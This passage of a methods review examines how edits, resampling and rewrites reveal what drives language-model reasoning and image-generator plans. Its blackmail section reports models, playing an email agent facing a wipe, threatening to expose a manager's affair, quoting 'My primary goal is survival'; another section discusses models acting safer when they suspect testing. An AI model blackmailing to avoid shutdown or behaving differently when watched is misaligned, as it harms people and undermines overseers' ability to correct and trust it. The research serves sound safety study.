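Such edits are off-policy. Whether a sentence is on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it, depends on the text before it. For example, "But is that ethical?" would be a natural continuation of a plan to threaten somebody, but a strange one after a list of emails sorted by date. Macar and colleagues therefore count a sentence from a different trace as off-policy, even if the same model wrote it. Some cases are in between, such as the traces in the transplant experiment, which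 the same model wrote under a slightly different prompt.

### Two ways an edit can mislead

An edit can make a piece of reasoning look less important than it is. Suppose a researcher changes one step to "12 × 2 = 26", and the model continues with "Wait, that should be 24" and answers correctly. The model may still use its own multiplications, even though the answer didn't change. It may have corrected the edited step because the error was obvious, and might have kept a subtler error of its own.

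The opposite mistake can occur when the model reacts to the oddness of the edit. Qwen 2.5-7B did this when it reversed the signs of its answers after Garcia's first placeholder sentence.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide evidence of both. They edited traces from nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All the traces were correct, and all nine models had solved every problem: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. At five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace, they made one of seven edits. Six of them affected a single step, by adding or substituting a correct step from another model, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about something else. The seventh paraphrased everything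 up to that point. The model that had written the trace then finished it eight times.

For most problems, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, whatever the edit. Small models did worse, and all models did worse when the edit came early. But the question was still in the context and every model could solve it, so a model could recover by working out the damaged part again. The original step may therefore have mattered even when the recovery rate was high.

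In the rest of the trace, the models did react to the edits. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose immediately after every edit except the paraphrase, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose even when the inserted step was correct. In one such case, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" before carrying on.

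The edits also made the traces longer. In all nine models, the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace more than the wrong step did (by 167% compared with 16% for QwQ-32B). The paragraph was about the history of slavery, so length alone is a poor measure of how much an edit matters to a maths problem. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before even after a correct step. Restarting the trace may have been enough to cause this, which could be tested by resuming from the same point without an edit.

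The paraphrase had the most consistent effect on accuracy, although it kept the content and fitted in smoothly. It removed many expressions of doubt. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences contained any, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models notice and repair errors, and that the paraphrase suppressed it. However, the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to the cut, while the other edits affected one step, so its larger effect may partly reflect how much text changed. Adding "Wait" after the edit tests their explanation more directly. On the logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit, made 10% of the way through, was the opening of an unrelated trace. It raised the rate by only 3.0 points after a paraphrase at the same point, and by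 0.2 points after a late paraphrase.

### Resampling a sentence

A researcher can avoid odd text by having the model write the alternative. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, introduced a method for doing this with single sentences, which Macar and colleagues later extended. It works as follows for a sentence S in a finished trace:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model write the rest 100 times. Each continuation opens with a new sentence, T, in the place of S.
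2. Discard the continuations in which T means roughly the same as S.
3. Cut the original trace just after S and let the model write the rest 100 times, so that all of these continuations contain S.
4. Compare how often each outcome occurs in the two sets.

To compare meanings, the researcher uses a separate network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Two sentences count as different if the similarity between their embeddings is below the median for the dataset.

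The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

importance(S) = KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

Here A is the outcome when S stays in the trace, A′ is the outcome after the model rewrites the trace from that point, and T ≉ S means the new sentence differs in meaning from S. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Im and colleagues applied to next-token predictions, but here it sums over final outcomes instead of tokens.

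Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the 100 continuations containing S end in blackmail. Of the 100 that start before S, 40 open with a sentence that means the same and 60 with something else, and 30 of those 60 end in blackmail. The researcher then compares a rate of 50% with a rate of 80%, which gives

0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

Without step 2, the other 40 continuations would raise the first rate to about 62% and lower the importance to 0.09. Step 2 filters out continuations that restate S because they don't show what happens when S is absent. The measure gives only the size of the effect, so it would be positive whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

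Letting the model finish the trace also changes which sentences look important. In one example from Bogdan and colleagues, the question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its 13th sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and from then on its continuations are much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. If the researcher makes the model answer immediately after that sentence, the sentence's effect doesn't show, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

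The same contrast appeared across 20 traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written for ten difficult maths problems. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer after each sentence, sentences containing calculations shifted the answers most. When they resampled instead, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still score low on importance under resampling, because once the plan is in place the model will do the calculation in almost any continuation.

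### When a removed idea comes back

A model can also reintroduce an idea that the researcher has removed, because everything that led to it is still in the context. If the researcher removes the sentence "Kyle is having an affair, which gives me leverage", the model may make the same observation three sentences later. The outcome will then hardly change, and the idea will seem unimportant even if the outcome depends on it.

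Macar and colleagues define an idea's resilience as the number of removals it survives. To measure it, a program removes a sentence, resamples from that point, and searches the whole continuation for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, the program cuts the trace just before the match and resamples again. It repeats this until a continuation contains no close match or it reaches a fixed limit.

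Their second measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which the idea stays away:

importance++(S) = KL[ p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A) ].

The first measure requires only the sentence that replaces S to differ from S. The second also requires every later sentence in the trace to differ from S.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from earlier research on misbehaving AI agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle, a manager, plans to wipe it at 5 pm, a few minutes away, and is hiding an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. Their traces often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

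The experiment used four large reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also sorted the sentences in the traces by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning or self-preservation.

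By the first measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. They differed once the measure required that the removed idea not reappear later. Self-preservation sentences then had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, while plan sentences, such as "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair", scored higher. Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting more of them also had almost no effect.

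A divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 is very small. For two equally likely outcomes, it would correspond to a shift of about two to four percentage points. Two samples of 100 from that same distribution would show a divergence of about 0.01 on average by chance. Unless the calculation pooled many continuations, averages well below 0.01 suggest that the outcome was already close to certain at many of these points, which would leave little room for any sentence to change it.

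Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like rationalisations than causes, but they present this as a null finding and not as proof that self-preservation plays no role. Their caution is justified because every continuation follows a prompt that describes the wipe and includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The threat could therefore influence the model directly, whether or not the model writes that it wants to survive. Resampling measures what the self-preservation sentences add to a prompt that already contains the threat. Testing the threat itself would require a version of the emails in which nobody plans to wipe Alex.

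The higher score for plan sentences also needs careful interpretation. Stating a plan to do something is so close to doing it that a continuation with nothing resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is very likely one in which the model doesn't threaten him. The second measure selects these continuations, so some of the difference it finds in their outcomes follows from the selection.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

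Macar and colleagues tested how much the source of an inserted sentence matters by adding a sentence to the trace that was meant to discourage blackmail. Each sentence contained an expression of doubt, an ethical concern, a mention of consequences, an alternative, a call for a pause or a question about the current approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from either another model's traces or a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. They also ran the experiment on whistleblowing, in which the model reports the manager's behaviour to others.

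The off-policy sentences changed the final outcome very little on average. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues chose insertion points where the original sentence was important, but randomly chosen points gave similar results.

They also examined the text around each insertion to see whether the model changed direction, only acknowledged the new sentence, or ignored it. The table gives the percentage of insertions the model ignored, including those from a separate test on MATH problems.

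| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored the resampled sentences least often, as one would expect if they fit better. On the maths problems, it ignored them most often and handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. The maths result makes it risky to assume that handwritten edits always understate an effect.

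These local reactions don't fully explain the difference in outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed direction after 67.4% of resampled sentences and after 62.0% to 64.7% of the others, a small gap compared with the difference in blackmail rates. A change of direction also isn't necessarily an improvement. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model considered emailing others about Kyle's behaviour to get him removed before he could carry out the wipe.

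The resampled sentences may also have had more effect because they were more specific. In one example, the model had been speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." This is about a particular idea, whereas a stock sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. The two sentences therefore differ in content as well as in how likely the model was to write them. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences using the probabilities that the model assigned to their words, and these too had less effect than resampled ones. So a high probability was not enough to make an inserted sentence effective, but the resampled sentences could have worked better either because they fit the model's own reasoning or because they were more specific. One could test this by rewording each resampled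 sentence by hand without changing its point, then comparing the effects of the two versions.

The effect of borrowed text is not always near zero. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to act immediately after a long piece of reasoning from a different decision, and its preferred action matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of cases. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that an altered reasoning text lowered a robot-control model's success rate by 20.8 percentage points even though the instruction was correct. An agent that must act immediately cannot write a correction first, and a long passage is probably harder to ignore than a single sentence.

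### What resampling can get wrong

Filtering by meaning can also select for other differences. Suppose the researcher removes an expression of doubt, and the model replaces it with an ethical objection in half of the remaining continuations. The measured importance then reflects the added objection as much as the missing doubt. Importance is always relative to what the model would have written instead, so it is worth reading some of the replacements before interpreting the score.

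The second measure makes this worse because it covers the whole continuation. A long continuation has more sentences that might resemble the removed one, so the filter tends to keep short continuations, which may have different outcomes for unrelated reasons. Resilience has a similar weakness. Each round moves the cut later, so an idea near the end of the trace has fewer chances to reappear than one near the beginning. A useful check would be to filter instead on a neutral sentence that recurs about as often, such as a remark about the time, and keep only the continuations where it doesn't recur. If the outcomes shift by the same amount, the selection is producing the effect.

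Similarity scores can also be wrong. "I should send this email" and "I should not send this email" share almost all their words and may get similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. Because the threshold is the median, half of the sentence pairs used to set it count as similar, even if few of them mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues compared importance with a measure that doesn't involve judging whether sentences are similar. They blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence and recorded how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some of this gap is expected because blocking attention aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention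 also puts the network in an unusual state, so it has its own version of the off-policy problem.

Sometimes a model writes the same sentence in all 100 continuations. The researcher then has no on-policy alternative to compare it with, and can only sample more or make an off-policy edit. Bogdan and colleagues also note that a conclusion may have several sufficient causes. If either of two earlier sentences is enough to produce it, resampling only one of them will change little.

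The method also requires a lot of computation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. With 100 continuations from each sentence, a trace of that length would require 14,400 continuations. If these were about as long as the text they replaced, the model would have to write roughly 30 million tokens. The repeated removals used to measure resilience would add to that total. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works, though they expect that choosing the positions more carefully would reduce the computation.

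### Comparing cuts at neighbouring steps

An easier approach is to make the same artificial change at several places in one trace and compare the results. If every version is equally odd, the oddness can't explain why one does more damage than another. Li, Yang and colleagues (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 2026) used this approach to test whether text still matters once a model seems to have settled on its answer. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer at each step, and looked for steps where this estimate hardly changed and no longer matched what the trace had stated so far.

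They cut the trace at such a step and had the model answer. For comparison, they also cut it one or two steps away and at a random step. Across 2,088 traces, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher with the chosen cut than with the random cut, but only 2.8 points higher than with the neighbouring cut. With only the random control, the effect would have looked almost three times as large. Neighbouring steps are a better control because they come at nearly the same stage of the argument.

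The remaining 2.8 points are hard to interpret. When a trace contained several suitable steps, Li, Yang and colleagues chose the one where the estimated probability of the correct answer was highest. A cut there should do better than a cut nearby even if the step is otherwise no different. The advantage over the neighbouring cut also varied by task, from 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction problems to close to zero on MATH. On PrOntoQA, another set of logic problems, the chosen cut did 4.5 points worse, though this could be due to chance.

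In a second experiment, they kept the whole trace but replaced one step with text of the same length from a different trace. Across 1,733 traces, replacing the chosen step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a neighbouring step and 2.1 for a random one. Since the borrowed text was out of place wherever it was inserted, this is reasonable evidence that the chosen steps contributed less to the final answer than other steps did.

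Li, Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the model ignored these steps when it originally produced its answer. The experiment can't establish this because the later steps remained in the trace. The model wrote them after reading the original step, so they may contain what that step contributed. This also helps explain why replacing any step, even an important one, reduced accuracy so little. Resampling avoids the problem by having the model write the later steps again.

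### Sentences about being evaluated

Models sometimes write in their traces that they may be being tested. If such a sentence makes a model behave more safely, safety tests will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. A researcher can study the sentence's effect on-policy, by comparing traces in which the model wrote it with traces in which it didn't, or off-policy, by inserting it into the trace.

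According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the results are mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff used both approaches on open-weight reasoning models and found that the remark had a limited effect on behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that models behaved more safely when they made such remarks, and that the remarks caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on the FORTRESS benchmark. Both findings can be right, since they concern different models and tests. The link Aranguri and Bloom found between the remarks and safer behaviour is a correlation, and a prompt that looks like a test could produce both.

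Recognising a test may affect a model's behaviour even if removing its remark about being tested does not. Aranguri estimated how likely models were to write such remarks at different points and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that the prompt largely determines whether the remark appears. If the model also responds directly to the cues in the prompt, its behaviour will stay the same when a researcher removes the remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that training models on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations made them score as safer, although they never mentioned being evaluated, which supports this possibility. To test for an effect of recognition, a researcher would have to change the cues in the prompt as well as the remark in the trace, as with the sentences about survival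 in the blackmail scenario.

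## Rewritten prompts and plans written before generation

A rewritten prompt that replaces the original question rarely changes only the wording. Suppose a program turns "How long does it take to get to Paris?" into "How long does the fastest direct train from London to Paris take?" The new version uses different words, is longer, contains facts the original lacked and allows fewer interpretations. A better answer could come from any of these changes.

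### Versions that separate the changes

| The answering model receives | Compare it with | The difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only | Original only | The total effect of rewriting |
| A paraphrase that adds nothing | Original only | The effect of new wording |
| Original plus the new facts | Original only | The effect of the facts and the added length |
| Rewrite only | Original plus the new facts | What the rewrite adds once the facts are available |
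| Original and rewrite together | Rewrite only | Whether the rewrite left out something useful |
| A rewrite by a model that never saw the question | An ordinary rewrite | How much depends on the rewriter having read the question |

In the Paris example, the new facts are that the user is in London and wants the fastest direct train. If the original question does as well as the rewrite once a sentence with these facts is in the prompt, the rewording was unnecessary. Giving the model both the original and the rewrite asks nearly the same question twice, so repetition might also help. The last comparison applies when the rewriter works on another part of the prompt, such as retrieved documents or the system prompt. A rewriter that reads the question may answer it, and the rewrite may then help only because it contains the answer.

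Some systems also use the rewritten question to search for documents, so the rewrite changes the evidence too. In *MiA-Signature* (2026), a paper on questions about long texts, rewriting the search query at each step helped on two benchmarks but lowered the score on NovelHopQA, whose questions require several separate pieces of evidence. The score probably fell because the new queries concentrated on whatever evidence the system had found first. To study the wording alone, a researcher has to use the same documents with both versions of the question.

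The measured effect also depends on how clear the original prompts are. *DQA* (2026), a study of an IT support assistant, found that query rewriting raised the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, perhaps because the test messages were clearer than many real ones.

### Rewriting questions with background information

Majurski and Matuszek (2026) tested several of these versions on 19 models in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*. Each question came with a background passage from which a language model had removed the answer. Another model used the passage to rewrite the question more precisely. The tested models answered the original or the rewritten question, with or without the passage.

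On a set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 13.9% of the original questions correctly and 37.2% of the rewritten ones. Across all models and datasets, the average differences that Majurski and Matuszek report imply the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points, assuming that every average covers the same combinations of model and dataset:

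| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0 | −0.4 |
| Rewritten question | +13.0 | +8.3 |

The passage didn't help with the original question and lowered accuracy on the rewritten one by almost five points. So on average, the rewrite did much better than the original question plus the facts. But a passage with its answer removed may be an especially poor way to supply facts, because it is on the right subject and can lead the model to look for an answer that isn't there. A fairer comparison would add only the facts that the rewriter used.

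Despite the average result, the rewrite had no consistent advantage over the original question with the passage on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam or on four sets of questions generated from recent documents. The rise from 13.9% to 37.2% may therefore come more from the facts than from the rewording. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that these questions require more reasoning, for which the full passage is useful. However, these are also the only questions that appeared after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. For the older datasets, the answer may have been in a model's training data, and a more explicit question may help the model retrieve it.

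A more serious problem is that the rewriter received the correct answer. It was instructed not to give the answer away, and another model rejected any rewrite that it judged to reveal more than the original question did. But a rewrite can give useful guidance without stating the answer. For example, a question about what kind of lasers contain zinc sulfide crystals became a question about which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers generally operate in. The passage never mentions the spectrum, so this property may have come from the rewriter's training or from the correct answer. Majurski and Matuszek describe the rewrite as equal in information to the original question with the passage, but that is true only if the correct answer didn't influence the rewrite. Repeating the rewriting without the answer would show how much of the gain remains.

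They also had each model rewrite the question and answer it in a single call, and the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering must be separate steps, perhaps because the two tasks compete for the model's attention. But the single call also changed other things. Each model had to produce its own rewrite, whereas in the main experiment even a model with one billion parameters received one from a model with at least 20 billion. The context also included the passage, which had lowered accuracy on rewritten questions before. And a single call can't include the correct answer without invalidating the test, so the model presumably had less information than the separate rewriter. A researcher could test the effect of separation alone by saving the rewrite from each single call and giving it back to the same model in a new call, with the same passage.

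Majurski and Matuszek propose that rewriting raises accuracy because it brings the question closer in meaning to the passage. In 222 of 243 results, both accuracy and the similarity between the question and passage embeddings rose. This is weak evidence, because a rewriter that works from a passage will produce questions that resemble it whether or not the resemblance helps. The similarity is also the same for every model that answers a given rewrite, so it can't explain why the rewrite helped some models more than others.

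### When the rewrite contains the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In some systems, a large model first condenses the passages, and a smaller model, the reader, then answers using the condensed text. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the condensed text helps because it is better organised or because it contains the answer. It contained the answer for about 80% of questions.

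Li, Hua and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a mask token wherever it appeared in the condensed text. As a placebo, they replaced a random piece of text of the same length. Across twelve combinations of reader, dataset and rewriting method, removing the answer lowered the reader's F1 score by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the reader's answer match the correct one. They conclude that better organisation can't account for most of the gain from rewriting.

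The experiment does not establish this. In the questions it used, the answer was in both the original passages and the condensed text, so its presence alone can't explain why the condensed text worked better. Removing the answer also caused the largest loss, 64 points, for GLM-4.7, a strong reader that had not gained from the rewriting. Its overall score was 72.1 with the condensed text and 73.7 with the original passages. A reader that has to find an answer in a text will do badly if the answer is missing, however the text was produced. A better test would also remove the answer from the original passages and check whether condensing them still helps.

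Li, Hua and colleagues also added the answer to condensed texts that lacked it. Adding it in a note at the beginning raised the score in ten of the twelve combinations, but by at most 9.7 points, while inserting it in the middle lowered the score in nine. By comparison, rewriting raised the overall score of one reader, Qwen2.5-7B, by 27 points on HotpotQA. The added-answer test used different questions, whose answers were also missing from the original passages, but the small gains suggest that having the answer somewhere in the text is not enough.

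The choice of mask affected the results, as Garcia's choice of placeholder did. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.1 points higher with the masked text than with the original passages. With four other substitutes for the answer, such as the word "thing" or a string of symbols, it scored 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than with the original passages, so the 4.1-point gain alone does not show that better organisation helped.

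In a further test, the rewriter condensed the passages without seeing the question. When Qwen2.5-72B did this for HotpotQA, the share of texts containing the answer fell from 79.3% to 49.8%, even though the texts were nearly four times as long. A longer text has more room for the answer, so the rewriter must often have included the answer because it had read the question. Because this test measured only what the texts contain, a researcher would still have to give the reader both kinds of text, matched in length, to find out how much of the gain depends on the rewriter seeing the question.

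### Rewriting instructions without seeing the problem

In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Quamar, Tastan and colleagues (2026) prevent the rewriter from adding an answer by never showing it the problem. Four copies of a small model work on a problem under different instructions, for example as an algebra specialist or a sceptical checker. The system compares their first answers, has them review one another's work, and picks the agent that seems most reliable. Given only the chosen agent's instructions and those of another agent, the model rewrites the other agent's instructions to include guidance from the chosen agent's, while keeping the other agent's role. The agents then revise their answers over several rounds, and a vote decides the result.

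The no-rewrite ablation leaves all the instructions unchanged and keeps the reviews, the later rounds and the vote. Rewriting raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 56.2% to 58.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 72.9% to 75.1% for Ministral-3-3B. Each gain is a total effect, because new instructions change an agent's answers, which the other agents then read.

A gain of two points could come from the chosen agent's guidance, but also from longer instructions or a general reminder to be careful. Quamar and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by taking the guidance from a random agent instead. Accuracy was 56.7%, half a point higher than without rewriting. The random agent was the chosen one on about a quarter of the problems. If guidance from the chosen agent adds 2.1 points and guidance from the others adds nothing, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2.1 ≈ 0.5 points, which matches the result.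 So rewriting may help only when the guidance comes from the chosen agent. But this is far from certain, because accuracy varied by about one point over three runs, both without rewriting and with a random agent.

In one example, the problem was to translate a sentence about one person introducing another into logical notation, and the algebra specialist had mixed up the people. Its rewritten instructions included double-checking variable assignments. In the next round it corrected its answer, although both answers it read from other agents were wrong. The system solved this problem in all three runs with rewriting and in one of three without. Quamar and colleagues note that a single example doesn't establish the mechanism.

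### Replacing the plan an image generator writes

Xu and colleagues apply substitution to image generators that write a planning text before generating an image. They replace only the planning text and hold fixed the user's prompt, the random seeds and the sampler (the procedure that produces the image).

Their main experiment uses BAGEL-7B-MoT and 215 prompts from WISE, a benchmark whose prompts describe a subject without naming it. For example, one prompt describes its subject as a bird that embodies French heritage. A separate judge model scores each image from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the benchmark's explanation of the subject. The average score without planning text was 0.87. The gains below are average differences over the same prompts, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07.

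| Planning text | Average words | Gain over no text |
|---|---|---|
| Filler as long as the generator's own reasoning | 139 | −0.05 |
| The generator's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| The generator's own name for the subject | 8 | +0.20 |
| A name from an unrelated language model | 8 | +0.18 |
| One sentence from that model | 30 | +0.34 |
| A correct reference description | 37 | +0.64 |
| The reference description plus the generator's own elaboration | 132 | +0.48 |

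Xu and colleagues distinguish three things a planning text can do: take up space in the generator's input (occupancy), identify the subject (identification), and add details about how to draw it (elaboration). They write the text as a pair t = (ι, ε), where ι is the identification and ε the elaboration. The filler has no ι, and its ε consists of general remarks about photography, such as that the lighting is soft. A bare name has an ι but no ε. They can estimate what each part contributes by keeping one and changing the other.

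Filler text gives no gain, so the mere presence of extra text does not improve the result here. A name alone gives about half the gain of the generator's own reasoning, and a sentence with a few identifying details gives nearly all of it. In a direct comparison, the sentence from the unrelated model scored 0.04 lower than the generator's own reasoning, with a standard error of 0.04, although it was less than a quarter as long.

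The evidence on elaboration is weaker. Adding the generator's own elaboration to the correct description lowered the score by 0.13. Xu and colleagues conclude that elaborating on a correct identification has no effect at best. But they took this elaboration from the generator's original reasoning, which was often about the wrong subject. For the French bird, the original reasoning had identified the subject as a spaniel in a palace. Removing the opening identification from such a text may leave details that fit a spaniel and contradict the correct description. Using only prompts where the original reasoning had the right subject would avoid this problem.

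The reference description has an advantage because it is the same explanation that the judge uses to score the image. Its gain of 0.64 therefore shows how much the generator can improve when the prompt includes what the judge will check, which is more information than the subject's name.

The same pattern also appeared in T2I-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning, and when the language model Qwen3-8B wrote plans for the image generator SDXL. In both systems, filler slightly lowered the score, the system's own plan raised it (by 0.27 and 0.18, respectively), and the reference description raised it most (by 0.76 and 0.41).

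The GenEval benchmark provides a version of the paraphrase control. Its prompts already state what the picture should contain, such as two dogs, so the model doesn't have to identify the subject. BAGEL's own reasoning raised accuracy from 88.0% to 90.4%, and a planning text that only restated the request raised it to 90.3%.

### Sorting prompts by what the model already knew

If identifying the subject is what matters, a name should help only when it is right. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked BAGEL to name the subject of each of 175 prompts in a separate call before choosing any planning text. BAGEL was right on 53% of them. Xu and colleagues then measured the gains separately for the prompts with right and wrong names.

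| BAGEL's guess | Score with no text | Own name | Own reasoning | Reference description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (92 prompts) | 0.94 | +0.33 | +0.55 | +0.67 |
| Wrong (83 prompts) | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.56 |

For a planning text a and a group r, the effect is

Δ(a | r) = E[score | a, R = r] − E[score | no text, R = r],

where R records whether the guess was right. This works because R depends only on the prompt and stays the same whichever text the generator receives. Both averages therefore cover the same prompts.

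For the prompts that BAGEL named correctly, images averaged 1.266 when drawn with the name and 0.940 when drawn without a planning text, so the name raised the average score by 0.326. Comparing 1.266 with 0.874, the average for all images drawn without a planning text, would overstate the effect as 0.392. The extra 0.066 arises because the prompts BAGEL named correctly were easier to draw than the full set.

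Each gain in the table is a causal effect within its group, but the difference between the groups is not a causal effect, because BAGEL may have been better both at naming familiar subjects and at drawing them once named. This is probably not the main explanation, because the reference description helped almost as much when BAGEL's guess was wrong as when it was right, so the generator could draw many of the wrongly guessed subjects once it had the right description.

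Xu and colleagues also grouped prompts by how well BAGEL drew them without a planning text. They used one random seed for grouping and another for measuring the gains, to limit regression to the mean. For prompts whose first image scored 0, the model's own reasoning raised the score by 0.61 and filler raised it by 0.04. For prompts whose first image scored 2, reasoning lowered the score by 0.07. The second result partly reflects a ceiling, since those prompts already averaged 1.88 out of 2 without a planning text.

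### Did the text reach the generator, and could the generator use it?

SDXL's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, and 93% of the plans that Qwen3-8B wrote for it were longer. When Xu and colleagues cut the plans at 75 tokens, 272 of 286 images were byte-identical to the originals. Telling the planner about the limit shortened the typical plan from 117 tokens to 47 and raised its gain from +0.18 to +0.28, but a single sentence naming and briefly describing the subject did at least as well.

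Changing a sentence in the plan can't always reveal such a cutoff. If the image stays the same, the encoder may have dropped the sentence, or the generator may have received it and been unable to use it. Xu and colleagues therefore moved sentences without changing them. They wrote plans for 20 scenes with vague prompts, such as "A photo of a kitchen windowsill". Each plan specified an object's colour, a number of objects, a left–right arrangement and something that should be absent. SDXL produced the right colour in 67% of images when the colour sentence was near the beginning of the plan. When 71 words of general remarks came before that sentence, the rate fell to 20%, about the same as when the plan didn't mention colour (22%). The rate did not fall for BAGEL, which can read longer texts.

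Another control moved the same sentences from BAGEL's plan into the user's prompt. If a detail fails in the plan but works in the prompt, the generator can draw it but doesn't take it from the plan. If it fails in both places, the problem lies mainly with the generator. These are the percentages of images that matched each detail:

| Detail | Not mentioned | In the plan | In the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
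| Colour | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Number of objects | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left–right arrangement | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Absence of an object | 83% | 70% | 73% |

The generator followed every detail a little better when it was in the prompt than in the plan, but counting was poor in both cases. Testing only the plan might have suggested that the generator ignores numbers in plans, although it has nearly as much trouble with numbers in the prompt. With 20 scenes and three images per scene, the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the lower rates after asking for an object to be absent could be due to chance.

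### The judge and the human raters

All the WISE scores come from an automatic judge, which could favour some kinds of image. Xu and colleagues had two people rate images for 40 new prompts without knowing which planning text had produced them, and compared their ratings with the judge's scores for the same prompts. The standard errors are between 0.09 and 0.15.

| Comparison | Human raters | Judge |
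|---|---|---|
| Filler minus no text | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| Own reasoning minus no text | +0.56 | +0.33 |
| Reference description minus no text | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| Reference description minus own reasoning | +0.03 | +0.38 |

The human raters confirmed that filler does little and that the reference description and the generator's own reasoning both help a lot. They didn't confirm that the description helps more than the reasoning, so Xu and colleagues withdrew that claim and treat the two as equal. The ratings don't establish equality either, because with a standard error of 0.11 they are still compatible with an advantage of about 0.2 for the description.

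An earlier check had missed the judge's bias. Four people rated 168 images, and the difference between their ratings and the judge's did not vary significantly with the planning text. But with only 21 images per text, the check could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45. Having people rate every version of the same prompt was more sensitive because differences between prompts cancelled out.

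A second automatic judge rescored all the images and ranked the planning texts for BAGEL in the same order as the first judge had. For the other two systems, it gave the unrelated model's sentence and the system's own plan almost the same score, whereas the first judge had scored the sentence higher by 0.13 and 0.11. Xu and colleagues say the second judge is from a different family, but both judges are Qwen models and may share some biases, so the human ratings are the stronger check.

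### Using a plan and producing it

These substitutions measure how much a planning text helps the renderer, the part of the system that draws the image. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the substitutions don't show whether writing the text took reasoning. A model might need several steps to work out which bird the prompt means and then write only its name, but the renderer would do just as well if the same name came from a lookup table.

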